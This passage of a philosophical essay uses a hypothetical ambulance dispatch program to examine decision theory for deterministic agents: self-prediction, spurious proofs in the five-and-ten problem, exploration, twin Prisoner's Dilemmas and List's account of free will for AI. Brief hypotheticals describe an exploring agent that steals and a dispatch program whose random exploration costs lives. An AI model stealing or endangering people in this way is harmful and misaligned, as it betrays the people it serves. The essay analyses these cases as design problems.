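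Hájek also denies that a rational agent must be certain of what it will choose. An agent may doubt its own rationality. Even if it is sure that it will choose the best option, it still has to work out which option that is. The dispatch program might contain a proof that it always picks the higher score, but it could not use this to predict where it would send the ambulance until it had computed both scores. An ideal agent that saw the answer at once would not need to deliberate. An agent that is certain of its choice is still able to choose otherwise, just as a diner who is sure that she will order red wine can still order white.

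Assigning probabilities to its own acts can be useful to an agent. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent could save time by giving less thought to options that look unattractive and are unlikely to be chosen. These probabilities matter more in a case called Death in Damascus, in which a man believes that Death will be waiting in whichever of two cities he goes to. As he inclines towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, and the other city looks safer. Brian Skyrms models such deliberation as a process in which the agent repeatedly revises the probabilities of its own acts until they settle.

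Liu and Price still defend Levi's thesis. They argue that the "transparency" of first-person reflection explains why a deliberator can't treat her own choice as just another thing to estimate, and they think Joyce and Levi disagree largely about terminology. The objections show that an agent can have a probability for what it will do while it deliberates. But Spohn is right that this probability shouldn't count in favour of the act. The gambler's estimate that he will gamble may be accurate, but it gives him no reason to gamble.

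### Dividing by zero

Some decision theories do need the probability of an act, because they calculate the value of an action from what is likely given that the agent takes it. The standard definition of a conditional probability is a ratio. If the dispatch program has proved that it will send the ambulance to B, then the probability that it sends the ambulance to A is zero, and

P(person at A lives | sent to A) = P(person at A lives and sent to A) / P(sent to A) = 0/0

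which is undefined. The program can no longer compare its options, although the road, the radio and the ambulance are exactly as they were. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that standard Bayesian theory makes this hard to avoid. It gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and what a known program does with known inputs is a logical truth. An ideal Bayesian agent that knew its own code and inputs would therefore know its action before it began to deliberate.

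Hájek prefers to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. The probability that the person at A lives if the ambulance goes there can then be 1 even if the probability that the ambulance goes is 0. The original dispatch program works this way, because its designers entered the figures for each action directly. Probabilities treated as basic are defined but not necessarily correct, so an agent that has to find the figures for itself still needs a way to work out what an untaken action would lead to.

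### An agent that searches for proofs

In 2010 the programmer Vladimir Slepnev proposed such a method in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*. He imagines two deterministic programs. The first, agent(), returns a number that stands for an action. The second, world(), runs agent() and returns a payoff. The agent can read the code of both. It searches for proofs, up to a maximum length, of statements of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u". When the search ends, it takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved.

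Slepnev applies this to Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the open one. In Slepnev's version, the prediction is another call to agent(), so it always matches the choice. The agent easily proves that taking both boxes implies $1,000 and that taking only the closed box implies $1 million, so it takes only the closed box. In the dispatch example, it would prove that choosing A implies an expected 1.0 lives and B implies 1.2, and it would choose B.

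It is surprising that this works, because in formal logic "p implies q" is true whenever p is false. Since the program will choose B, the statement "choosing A implies that a million people live" is true. If the program acted on true implications, it could justify anything.

The agent acts only on implications it can prove, which protects it from acting on absurd ones. Suppose it found a proof that it won't choose A. It could then prove that choosing A implies a million lives saved, so it would choose A. But then it would have proved something false about its own output, which can't happen if its axioms are consistent. So within the limits of its search, the agent never proves that it won't take an action early enough to exploit the absurd implications. The implication with the highest payoff is also true in the ordinary sense, because the agent performs the action and the payoff follows.

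The agent can't use this reasoning to predict itself. As a commenter on the post worked out, it would first have to prove that its axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this strength can't prove their own consistency. Even if the agent has complete knowledge of its code and unlimited computing time, its choice remains open to it in Kapitan's sense until it finishes deliberating.

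According to another comment, the argument shows that the winning implication is correct, but it doesn't show in any comparable sense what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose that world() pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. An agent that used probabilities instead of proofs might be 99% confident that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and that action 2 implies a payoff of 5. It would choose action 2 and receive 5. Both implications would then be true, the first because the agent didn't take action 1, so the agent would have chosen badly without believing a false implication.

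### The five-and-ten problem

A small change in the design can lead an agent that uses proofs to make this mistake. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and gets the amount it takes. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to some payoff x and taking the $10 leads to some payoff y, with x greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise. If it searches for long enough, it always finds one and takes the $5, even though the $10 is worth more.

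The reason is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. In this context □P means that P is provable, not that P is settled as in the logic of branching time. Löb's theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

If it is provable that a proof of P would make P true, then P is provable. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P is provable. A long enough search finds the proof, or finds another one that also ranks the $5 higher. Either way, the agent takes the $5.
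2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. A proof of P would therefore make P true. This reasoning uses only the agent's code, the payoffs and elementary logic, so it can itself be turned into a formal proof.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
5. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true. The statement that it would get $0 for taking the $10 is a *spurious counterfactual*, a formally valid but misleading conclusion about an action, derived from the fact that the agent doesn't take it. A longer search makes the outcome worse, since an agent with a very short search would have given up and taken the $10. As in Velleman's account, the prediction comes true because the agent makes it, but here the agent ends up worse off.

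A dispatch program with this design might send the ambulance to B unless it could prove that A was better. It would then prove that nobody would be saved if the ambulance went to B, and send it to A. People who decide not to help someone sometimes tell themselves that their help would have made no difference. The program would have a valid proof of this, but the proof would depend entirely on the program not sending the ambulance to B.

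The example may seem rigged, because the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it doesn't. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider an agent that treats the actions alike. It searches for proofs about the payoffs, shortest first, and takes whichever action has the higher payoff according to the first one it finds. This agent takes the $10, since the correct proof is very short. But if someone replaces the world with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, the correct proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length, and the agent finds the spurious proof first.

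### Judging oneself and judging another program

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a proof-based algorithm that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the actions and checks whether Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the action implies the outcome. It returns the first action for which there is a proof, or the first action on its list if no such proof exists.

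In the five-and-ten problem, the algorithm starts by looking for a proof that one of its actions implies getting $10. If it could prove that taking the $5 implies getting $10, it could also prove that it doesn't take the $5, because taking the $5 yields $5. But finding that proof would make it take the $5, so no such proof exists if the axioms are consistent. The algorithm then proves that taking the $10 implies getting $10, and it takes the $10 before looking for any proof that the $10 is worthless.

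The same reasoning works in general. Suppose the axioms prove that the algorithm won't return some action a. Then they also prove that a implies the best outcome, so the algorithm returns either a, which would be a contradiction, or another action it has already proved leads to the best outcome. So either the algorithm gets the best outcome, or the axioms don't rule out any action and every implication the algorithm finds is genuine.

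This protection disappears when the algorithm evaluates a different program. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs Low, where the payoffs are 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it proves that the program never outputs Med, and therefore that outputting Med implies a payoff of 3. It then reports that Med is the best action, although High is. If the algorithm were evaluating itself, acting on a spurious proof would refute the proof, but here its answer has no effect on what the other program outputs, so the proof stands.

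Proof search is therefore a poor basis for blame. By the time the relative complains, the dispatch program's choice is as fixed as the constant Low, and an investigator using the algorithm could prove that sending the ambulance to A would have had any result at all. An agent that reviewed its own past decisions this way would have the same problem. The method applies to a choice the agent is still making, but much moral judgement concerns past choices.

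The algorithm is meant to define the best choice, not to be run in practice, because checking whether a proof exists would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given search will ever end. The algorithm can also fail if an action leads to different outcomes by chance, or if the axioms are too weak to prove what an action leads to.

### Acting against a proof

One remedy is to prevent the agent from proving what it will do. Before it compares payoffs, the agent searches for a proof that it won't take one of its options. If it finds one, it immediately takes that option. Decision theorists call this "playing chicken with the universe". If the axioms are consistent, the agent never finds such a proof, and it goes on to compare payoffs.

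The rule blocks the five-and-ten argument at its first step. If P were provable, the agent could combine it with the fact that taking the $10 yields $10, and conclude that it won't take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10, and P would be false. A proof of P no longer makes P true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

A rule that makes an agent take any action it proves it won't take is harmless only if the agent never has to follow it. If an engineer gave an ambulance dispatch program a false axiom that implied the program would not send the ambulance to an empty field, the program would send it there. People also generally want a decent agent to be certain that it won't do some terrible things, and the rule prevents this self-knowledge. A designer could apply the rule only to a short list of acceptable options, but would then have to decide in advance what belongs on the list.

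An agent can also act against predictions that come from outside. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), the philosopher Amanda Askell considers the thesis that if an agent is free to choose, its action can't always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if it doesn't choose at random. This thesis is in one respect weaker than Levi's. For example, nobody can announce a correct prediction to a program that reads the prediction and does the opposite, although an observer who keeps quiet can still predict what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant note the opposite danger in the version of their work published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If an agent would fulfil more than one prediction, a predictor can control what it does by choosing which one to announce.

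### Random exploration

The zero in the denominator would also disappear if the agent were always slightly unsure what it was going to do, perhaps because its hardware might fail. But the resulting probabilities may be useless. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because it would be malfunctioning. If it always goes left for that reason, it has learned nothing about the right path itself. Uncertainty also doesn't always prevent spurious proofs. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when it reasons about the case where it does.

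A better approach is to make the agent take each action now and then, with a small probability ε. Over many similar choices, it sees what each action leads to and can correct a false belief that the $10 is worthless. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it might treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

In moral matters, this method can harm people. If the dispatch program went to A at random on one night in a hundred, it would make about ten such trips over 1,000 nights like the one in the example. Each trip would save 0.2 fewer lives on average, so about two more people would die. Exploring in a simulation would be safer, but the results would be only as informative as the simulation's model of the world.

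Exploration can also give the wrong answer. In an example from MIRI's version, an agent in a world of agents that explore applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants to hire someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. If the agent steals through random exploration, the theft may go well for it, because the interviewer can't predict it or sees no point in punishing an anomaly. The agent might learn from this that stealing has good results. But if it stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and wouldn't trust it. Exploration shows what follows from an unpredictable action, and other people may respond quite differently to an action that reflects what the agent is like.

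### Intervention and the identical twin

An agent could also intervene on its own action, as McCarthy and Hayes did by cutting an automaton's output lines. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the agent draws a graph of causes and effects, removes the arrows that lead into its action, sets the action to each option in turn and works out the consequences. *Causal decision theory* uses this method and recommends the action with the best expected consequences.

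Intervention deals with the five-and-ten problem easily. If we set the action to taking the $10, the payoff is $10, whatever the agent has proved about itself. It also works for the relative's complaint, because we can set an action that the program has already failed to take. Soares and Fallenstein object that the method doesn't specify how to find the single point in the graph that represents the agent's action. A detailed enough description would contain only transistors, and an agent might be spread over several machines.

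Their other objection concerns agents that resemble each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose that the players are identical deterministic programs, that each knows this, and that they can't communicate. Neither choice causes the other, so an intervention on one player's action leaves the other's unchanged. If the other cooperates with probability p, the player expects

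2p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 from defecting.

Defecting is better by 1 for every value of p, so both programs defect and get 1. If both had cooperated, each would have got 2. The calculation assumes that the players can act differently, but identical programs with identical inputs never do. The independence condition in stit logic rests on the same assumption, because it requires a history for every combination of choices.

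Many decision theorists accept this result and hold that defecting is rational even against a perfect copy, because one player's choice can't influence the other's. Soares and Fallenstein think it is better to cooperate with a copy of oneself. They propose changing the output of the algorithm that both players run, instead of the physical output of one machine. Both players then get 2 if the algorithm returns "cooperate" and 1 if it returns "defect". Wei Dai and Yudkowsky discovered this idea independently, and it is central to Dai's *updateless decision theory*.

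The copy needn't be perfect. If the other player does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever their choices match more than 75% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI system could be in this situation with its own programmers, who might be able to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate.

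Changing an algorithm's output raises a difficulty that cutting a wire doesn't. A machine could have sent a different signal, at least in a model, but it is logically impossible for a given algorithm to return a different output for the same input. Evaluating the change therefore requires reasoning from a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. It also requires recognising the same algorithm when it is disguised or written in another programming language, and working out which other algorithms would change with it. Soares and Fallenstein offer no general method for this, and they aren't sure that a satisfactory one exists.

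### Agents that predict their own actions

More recent work no longer tries to keep the agent ignorant of itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions as well as everything they will observe. An ordinary Bayesian agent in reinforcement learning considers many possible environments and treats its own way of choosing as separate from them. These agents instead consider many possible universes, each of which includes the agent itself. They learn about their own behaviour by observing what they do, just as they learn about the rest of the world.

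The agent's own actions can therefore be evidence about other agents. Two AI systems may act alike because they are copies of the same base model, or because they independently reached similar solutions to the same task. If the agent thinks another agent probably resembles it, choosing to cooperate makes it more confident that the other will cooperate too. Meulemans and colleagues connect this with *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action one would most like to learn one had taken. Their agent cooperates with an identical twin, without needing to read the twin's code, because it expects a payoff of 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

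They prove that if the true universe is among those that each agent considers possible, the agents' behaviour approaches a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. They also show that a preference for simple hypotheses leads an agent to expect agents to resemble each other, because a universe of similar agents takes less information to describe. These results are about idealised agents. The most general version starts with a prior over all computable universes, which no real machine could calculate exactly.

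This research supports Hájek against Levi and Spohn, because in it an agent's predictions of its own acts help it to choose well. But the agent must give each option a probability above zero. Meulemans and colleagues define conditional probability as a ratio, which is undefined when the condition has a probability of zero. An agent that was certain it would defect could not use that ratio to work out what to expect if it cooperated.

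Treating one's action as evidence can also lead to bad decisions. The anaesthetist who thinks her patient is less likely to have an empty stomach if she gives the drug reasons like the cooperating twin, and she wrongly concludes that she should withhold it. Soares and Fallenstein's proposal separates the two cases because a different output from the shared algorithm would change what the twin does, but a different decision by the anaesthetist would not change what her patient ate an hour before. An agent that relied only on correlations would need another way to distinguish these cases.

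## Are a deterministic program's alternatives real?

The dispatch program has good reason to compare A with B, but given its code and that night's figures, it was always going to send the ambulance to B. McCarthy, as a compatibilist, saw no problem with this, but incompatibilists do. Their most influential argument is the *consequence argument*, which van Inwagen named.

### The consequence argument

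If determinism is true, everything we do is a consequence of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. It isn't up to us what happened before we were born or what the laws are. Van Inwagen concludes that the consequences of these things, including our present acts, aren't up to us either.

In the formal version, Np means that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, a choice about whether p is true. The expression p ⊃ q is true unless p is true and q is false, and □ here means that something is logically necessary. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* sets out the two rules of inference:

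Alpha: from □p, infer Np.

Beta: from Np and N(p ⊃ q), infer Nq.

Alpha is hard to dispute, since nobody has a choice about whether two and two make four. The argument depends mainly on Beta, which, as *The Consequence Argument* explains, transfers our powerlessness over the past and the laws to the present act.

Let P₀ be the complete state of the world before there were any agents, L the laws of nature, and P the statement that the ambulance goes to B.

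1. □((P₀ & L) ⊃ P). This follows from determinism.
2. □(P₀ ⊃ (L ⊃ P)). This is step 1 rearranged.
3. N(P₀ ⊃ (L ⊃ P)), from step 2 by Alpha.
4. NP₀. Nobody has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(L ⊃ P), from steps 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL. Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. NP, from steps 5 and 6 by Beta.

If the world is deterministic, then neither the program nor its engineers ever had a choice about where the ambulance went.

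We can also adapt the argument to a deterministic program in a world that may not be deterministic. Let P₀ be the program's complete state and inputs just before it starts to compare the calls, and let L be the rules by which its hardware runs. Step 1 is then true by design. The engineers had a choice about the code, so N has to mean that the program itself has no choice from that moment on. The conclusion is narrower, but quantum indeterminism would not refute it.

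Thomas McKay and David Johnson challenged the logic in 1996 by showing that Alpha and Beta together imply that if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about whether both are true. Suppose Ann leaves a coin in a drawer all day. It didn't land heads, and she had no choice about that, because she couldn't have made it land heads. The same goes for tails. But she did have a choice about whether it landed neither way, because she could have tossed it. Van Inwagen responded by redefining N so that, roughly, Np requires that p would still have been true whatever anyone could have done. Ann's coin is then no counterexample, because it might have landed heads if she had tossed it.

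The philosopher Ted Warfield raised a different objection, which appears on Information Philosopher. Incompatibilism is a claim about every possible deterministic world, so van Inwagen would have to show that steps 4 and 6 are necessarily true, not just true in the actual world. An incompatibilist can answer that it is hard to imagine a world where anyone has a choice about the remote past. Also, the relative of the person at A is complaining about one actual program, so a weaker conclusion about the actual world is enough for that complaint.

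### "It would have, if it had chosen to"

In 1912 the philosopher G. E. Moore suggested that "she could have done otherwise" means that she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to. This *conditional analysis* makes the ability to do otherwise compatible with determinism. If the dispatch program had selected A, the ambulance would have gone to A, so in Moore's sense the program could have sent it there.

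Anyone who accepts this must reject a step of the consequence argument. P₀ and L together imply that the ambulance goes to B, so a situation in which the program selects A must differ from the actual one in its past or its laws. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'*, defend a conditional analysis on either option, whether the past would have been different or a small local miracle would have occurred. To avoid the standard counterexamples, they also require an agent's free actions to cohere with its "personality frame".

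Those counterexamples go back to the 1960s. Roderick Chisholm objected that a man who would have acted differently if he had chosen to may still have been unable to choose differently. Keith Lehrer imagined someone who refuses a red sweet because of a pathological aversion to anything that looks like a drop of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it. The dispatch program would have a similar defect if a programmer had fixed A's score at −1,000, whatever the data. The ambulance would still go to A if the program selected A, but no data could lead the program to select it. The conditional analysis therefore wrongly implies that the program is able to send the ambulance there.

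List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, adapts a logical test from Lehrer. Suppose an agent doesn't try to do X, and if it doesn't try, it can't do X. It follows that the agent can't do X, but it doesn't seem to follow that it would have failed if it had tried. So "can" and "would if it tried" appear to mean different things. This test is less convincing than the example of the sweets, because someone who accepts the conditional analysis will take "it can't do X" to mean "it wouldn't succeed if it tried" throughout, and then it does follow that the agent would have failed if it had tried.

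The legal philosopher Michael Moore adds a second condition, that the agent would have chosen otherwise if it had wanted to badly enough. If we treat the scores as the program's wants and the figures as what shapes them, the defective program fails this condition, because no figures would make it favour A. The original passes, because it would have selected A if the chance of a clear road had been 0.4. List (2023), in *Mechanical Choices*, objects that both conditions can be true even if it was impossible for the agent to want or choose anything else. The nearest situation in which the program received a figure of 0.4 might be one in which the universe had begun differently. List admits this objection relies on incompatibilist intuitions, though he thinks many people share them.

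Other compatibilists say an agent can do otherwise if it has a disposition to do so in suitable circumstances. List imagines a pianist who generally plays a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition. She still has the disposition, but she can do little to play better that day.

### Miracles and slight differences

David Lewis argued in 1981 that "having a choice about the laws" has two senses. In the strong sense, an agent has such a choice if it can do something that would itself break a law or cause something else to break one. Nobody can do this, so nobody can raise a hand faster than light. In the weak sense, an agent has such a choice if it can do something such that, if it did it, some event would have broken a law. According to Lewis, someone in a deterministic world who keeps her hand down still has the ordinary ability to raise it. If she had raised it, a small miracle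 would have occurred beforehand, but her raising it would not have been the miracle or have caused it. Lewis thought that compatibilists needed only the weak sense. Step 6 is false in that sense, and in the strong sense it is true but the conclusion doesn't follow.

In the dispatch program, the miracle could be a single bit of memory that flips for no physical reason. In the usual computer format for decimal numbers, one such flip turns 0.6 into 0.15. The program would then compare 1.0 for A with 0.3 for B and choose A, although nothing it did would have broken a law of nature. But a bit could instead flip after the comparison, in the memory cell that holds the selected destination. The ambulance would then go to A because of a malfunction, not because the program chose A. Lewis's theory of counterfactuals favours situations that match the actual past for as long as possible, which makes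 a late miracle hard to exclude. Van Inwagen replied that even with the distinction between the two senses, compatibilists have to believe that free will requires an ability to perform miracles. This reply seems unfair to Lewis unless the decision itself is the miracle.

In *Nihil Obstat*, Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle discuss a later account that Lewis left in outline when he died in 2001. On this account, someone is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to it, where an obstacle is something that robustly prevents it. A broken radio looks like an obstacle to sending the ambulance to A. The program's own comparison is a less clear case. It would have ruled out A for any figure above 0.5, so it prevents A fairly robustly, but people don't usually regard an agent's reasons for doing one thing as an obstacle to its doing another.

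As List describes their view, Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett use a "broad method", on which an agent could have done otherwise if it does otherwise in some very similar situation. This leaves some "wiggle room" around the actual situation, while the "narrow method" they reject considers only situations identical to it. The broad method fits the way engineers test programs, since running one again on the same data reveals nothing new about what it can do. But the answer depends on the amount of wiggle room. If we let the figure for the road vary between 0.55 and 0.65, the program always chooses B, but it sometimes chooses A if the range is 0.45 to 0.75. List finds the method somewhat ad hoc because it gives no rule for choosing the range.

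The compatibilist replies each let something vary that the incompatibilist holds fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incompatibilism notes that anyone who just asserts that real choices must be consistent with the actual past and laws is restating incompatibilism, not arguing for it. The consequence argument does better because it starts from the more modest claim that we can't change the past or the laws. But compatibilists can accept that claim in the sense in which it is obviously true and reject it in the sense the argument needs.

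### Possibility at the level of the agent

List offers a principled way to decide which facts to hold fixed. He draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who observed that "can" is always short for "can, in view of" something. A traveler can get from London to Paris by plane, train or bus in view of the available transport, but perhaps only by bus in view of their budget. When people say that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, List thinks they mean in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of the entire physical history of the world.

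Determinism implies that only one future is physically possible. This rules out alternative actions only if we also accept what List calls the *linking assumption*, that an agent with one physically possible future has only one possible action. He argues that this assumption is false because physics and psychology describe the world at different levels of detail. A *micro-state* is a complete physical description of an agent and its surroundings. A *macro-state* describes them in the terms we use to explain what agents do, such as beliefs and goals. Each micro-state corresponds to exactly one macro-state, but many micro-states can share a macro-state, just as many arrangements of air molecules can produce the same weather.

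An example with only four micro-states shows what follows from this. Suppose a macro-level description of the dispatch program includes the two calls, the free ambulance and the doubtful road, but not the exact figure.

| Micro-state at time 1 | Macro-state at time 1 | Micro-state at time 2 | Macro-state at time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ (stored figure is 0.4) | Two calls, one ambulance, doubtful road | s₃ | Ambulance sent to A |
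| s₂ (stored figure is 0.6) | Two calls, one ambulance, doubtful road | s₄ | Ambulance sent to B |

The micro-level is deterministic, since s₁ always leads to s₃ and s₂ always leads to s₄. But s₁ and s₂ share a macro-state, and that macro-state can lead to either destination. In List's terms, an action is *agentially possible* at a given time if the agent takes it in some macro-level history that matches the actual one up to that time. The actual micro-state is s₂, so the program sends the ambulance to B. The history through s₁ is the same at the macro-level until the ambulance leaves, so sending it to A was also agentially possible.

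Rong and Ding's model branched in the same way when the recorded state left something out, and nothing in the model justified leaving out one detail rather than another. List answers that our best theory of the agent's behaviour determines the level of detail. In economics and psychology, such theories describe people as choosing from several available actions. List thinks we should believe in whatever our best explanations require, provided it doesn't conflict with the rest of science. Physicists have the same kind of reason to believe in electrons.

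In his paper on AI, List says that a system has free will if it meets three conditions. It must have *intentional agency*, meaning that it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must also have *alternative possibilities*, in the agential sense. Finally, it must have *causal control*, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. For example, List's intention to vote "yes" causes him to raise his arm because he would raise it in similar circumstances if he had the intention, and wouldn't if he lacked it. A detailed description of his neurons would be too specific to count as the cause in this sense, since he would also have raised his arm if a few neurons had fired differently.

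List argues that when we explain an action by an agent's intentions, we already assume the second condition, that the agent had alternatives. To explain why someone voted for a party, we assume that she had several parties to choose from, evaluated them in some way and chose one. We often ask the same kind of question about AI systems, such as why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping. An agent can have alternatives and still be predictable. List's friends know that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he could order something else.

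### Why the dispatch program doesn't qualify

On List's account, we should attribute free will to a system only if treating it as an agent that makes choices explains its behavior clearly better than other explanations do. He therefore denies that a chess computer that evaluates every legal move and plays the best one has free will. We can explain its moves equally well without mentioning choice, as the result of a function that assigns a next position to each position on the board. We can also explain a thermostat's behavior without mentioning choice. If an AI system is too complex for any other kind of explanation to be practical, List thinks we may have reason to attribute free will to it.

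The dispatch program can be classed with the chess computer, since "it goes to B whenever the chance of a clear road is above 0.5" explains every decision it makes. McCarthy's standard was lower, and a tic-tac-toe program that searched through its moves could meet it. In a footnote, List mentions the possible objection that if we have to use the chess computer's goals to define the function from positions to moves, we may not have eliminated choice from the explanation. Nobody could write out that function for chess position by position, so in practice we usually describe it by the program's goals. The dispatch program's threshold of 0.5 is different, because we can state it without mentioning lives saved.

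List's account also raises a more serious problem for the program. The figure of 0.6 is the closest thing the program has to a belief about the road, so a description of it as an agent should include that figure. But the table branches only because its macro-states leave the figure out. If we add it, along with the goal of saving as many people as possible and the rule of choosing the higher score, only B remains possible. List accepts that this kind of determinism, in which an agent's psychology leaves it only one action, would undermine free will. He doesn't think it applies to human beings, because theories of human behaviour usually predict only probabilities, and because people sometimes act against their own preferences, which a program that always follows its scores never does.

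### Objections to List's account

Critics may say that branching at the macro-level only reflects what the description leaves out. List replies that determinism and indeterminism are always relative to a level of description, and that it would be arbitrary to count only the lowest level as real. We don't regard ecosystems or institutions as less real than electrons just because they belong to a higher level. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only fundamental physics is real. But we can accept that beliefs and choices are real and still doubt that a particular agent could have done otherwise on a particular occasion.

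Menges (2021), in *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*, makes this point with the example of Afia, who wants a drink of water. Two physical states could realise her desire, one that leads to her getting up and one that leads to her staying at her desk. She gets up, so we infer that she was in the first. In List's sense she could have stayed at her desk. But there is also an ordinary sense in which she couldn't have, because the only course open to her from her actual state was to get up. Menges doesn't claim that this second sense is the only correct one. If Afia becomes a physicist and someone asks whether she could have become a lawyer, the question might be about her talents, about what was consistent with her earlier state of mind, or about what was really open to her.

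*Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities* (Sekatskaya and Gebharter, 2024) also defines alternatives in terms of access, so that an agent has them only if she has access to one possible world where she acts and another where she doesn't. The table shows that there is a world in which the program sends the ambulance to A, but not that the program could reach that world from s₂. *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon* (Gebharter, 2019) uses a simple probabilistic model to argue that, on List's own assumptions, physical determinism makes it impossible for agents to do otherwise.

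Menges also doubts that List's alternatives matter for blame. In one example, two physicists, Charlie and Dadi, each kill Afia to stop her from winning the Nobel Prize. They have the same desires, doubts and intentions. They differ only in that other physical states could have realised Charlie's state of mind, one of which would have led him to spare her, while only one physical state could have realised Dadi's. In List's sense, Charlie could have done otherwise and Dadi couldn't. Yet it seems absurd to blame Charlie and excuse Dadi for that reason. Menges suggests first asking what kind of control would make blame fair, and then looking for it in the agent's psychology.

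Explaining an agent's choice can require that the agent had several options without requiring that it could carry out more than one of them. If the dispatch program's radio is broken, the program can carry out neither option, but an explanation of why it selected B still has to mention both. List considers adding the condition that the agent would have succeeded if it had tried, which the program with the broken radio would not meet. This would bring back the conditional analysis, but only as part of the account.

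*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that List's three conditions are too weak because they describe only *functional autonomy*, the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without human intervention. On this view, free will in a stronger sense also requires an agent to revise its ultimate goals in light of its values, which requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride. Current AI systems lack these, according to the paper. It warns of "algorithmic responsibility evasion", in which developers blame the system for what they built. It also cites experiments in which people attributed free will to robots only if they assumed that the robots were conscious.

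Those experiments show how people use the term, which doesn't settle what free will requires. The worry about developers also applies less to List than the critique suggests, because he says moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. A developer who claims that "the system decided" can't use his account as an excuse. The demand for revisable goals is more persuasive, because a system whose designers fixed its goals seems less like the author of its actions. But this concerns where the goals come from rather than whether the system had alternatives.

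Blum and Blum, as quoted by List, set a much higher standard by defining free will as "the ability to violate physics". By that definition, a deterministic robot that believed it had free will would be mistaken. They call the belief right, but it is right only in the weaker sense of *exercising* free will, which they define as choosing between two or more options. Humans don't meet the first definition either, so failing to meet it is not a limitation specific to programs.

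### Obligation in a deterministic world

If "ought" implies "can", and a deterministic agent can never do anything but what it does, then it never ought to have done anything else. Elzein's *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* examines how much of morality this would eliminate. An agent could still be obliged to do what it actually does, so obligations would remain, but none would ever go unfulfilled. For example, if the dispatch program sent the ambulance to B, it had no obligation to send it to A, even if the road was blocked.

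The philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji argues for the stronger conclusion that determinism rules out all obligations. His argument needs the further principle that an agent ought to do something only if it is also able not to do it. This is close to what van Berkel and Lyon call refrainability. Elzein rejects the principle. She says she could never bring herself to saw off a healthy child's arms, but is still obliged not to. She argues that, unlike demanding the impossible, demanding something that a person will inevitably do is not unreasonable.

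One use of Haji's principle is to exclude obligations to bring about what will happen anyway. Suppose that we ought to bring about the best outcome we can. The sun will rise tomorrow in every outcome we could bring about, so we seem to have an obligation to make it rise. Haji's principle excludes this obligation because nobody can stop the sun from rising, and the negative condition in deliberative stit has a similar effect. Elzein suggests limiting obligations to outcomes that depend on our intentions, which also excludes the sunrise but keeps the obligation not to mutilate children.

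Elzein argues that the weaker conclusion makes little difference to someone deciding what to do. In her example, Ada's uncle collapses while she is alone with him. If he dies today, she will inherit his fortune and his two small children will have nothing. Ada believes she is obliged to call an ambulance only if she in fact calls one. But she can still see that calling is better, and both choices are epistemically open to her until she decides. Doubt about whether she can succeed would not excuse her from trying. Similarly, if a hospital loses power and only one person can reach the generator button, that person should press it even if it might not work.

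The conclusion has the uncomfortable implication that if Ada lets her uncle die, she never had a duty to save him. Elzein replies that people can avoid other duties too, for instance by not making a promise or not having children. The comparison doesn't fully answer the worry, because someone who never has children leaves no child hungry, but if Ada walks away, her uncle dies. Similarly, the relative in the dispatch example could still say that it would have been better to send the ambulance to A, but not that the program should have done so.

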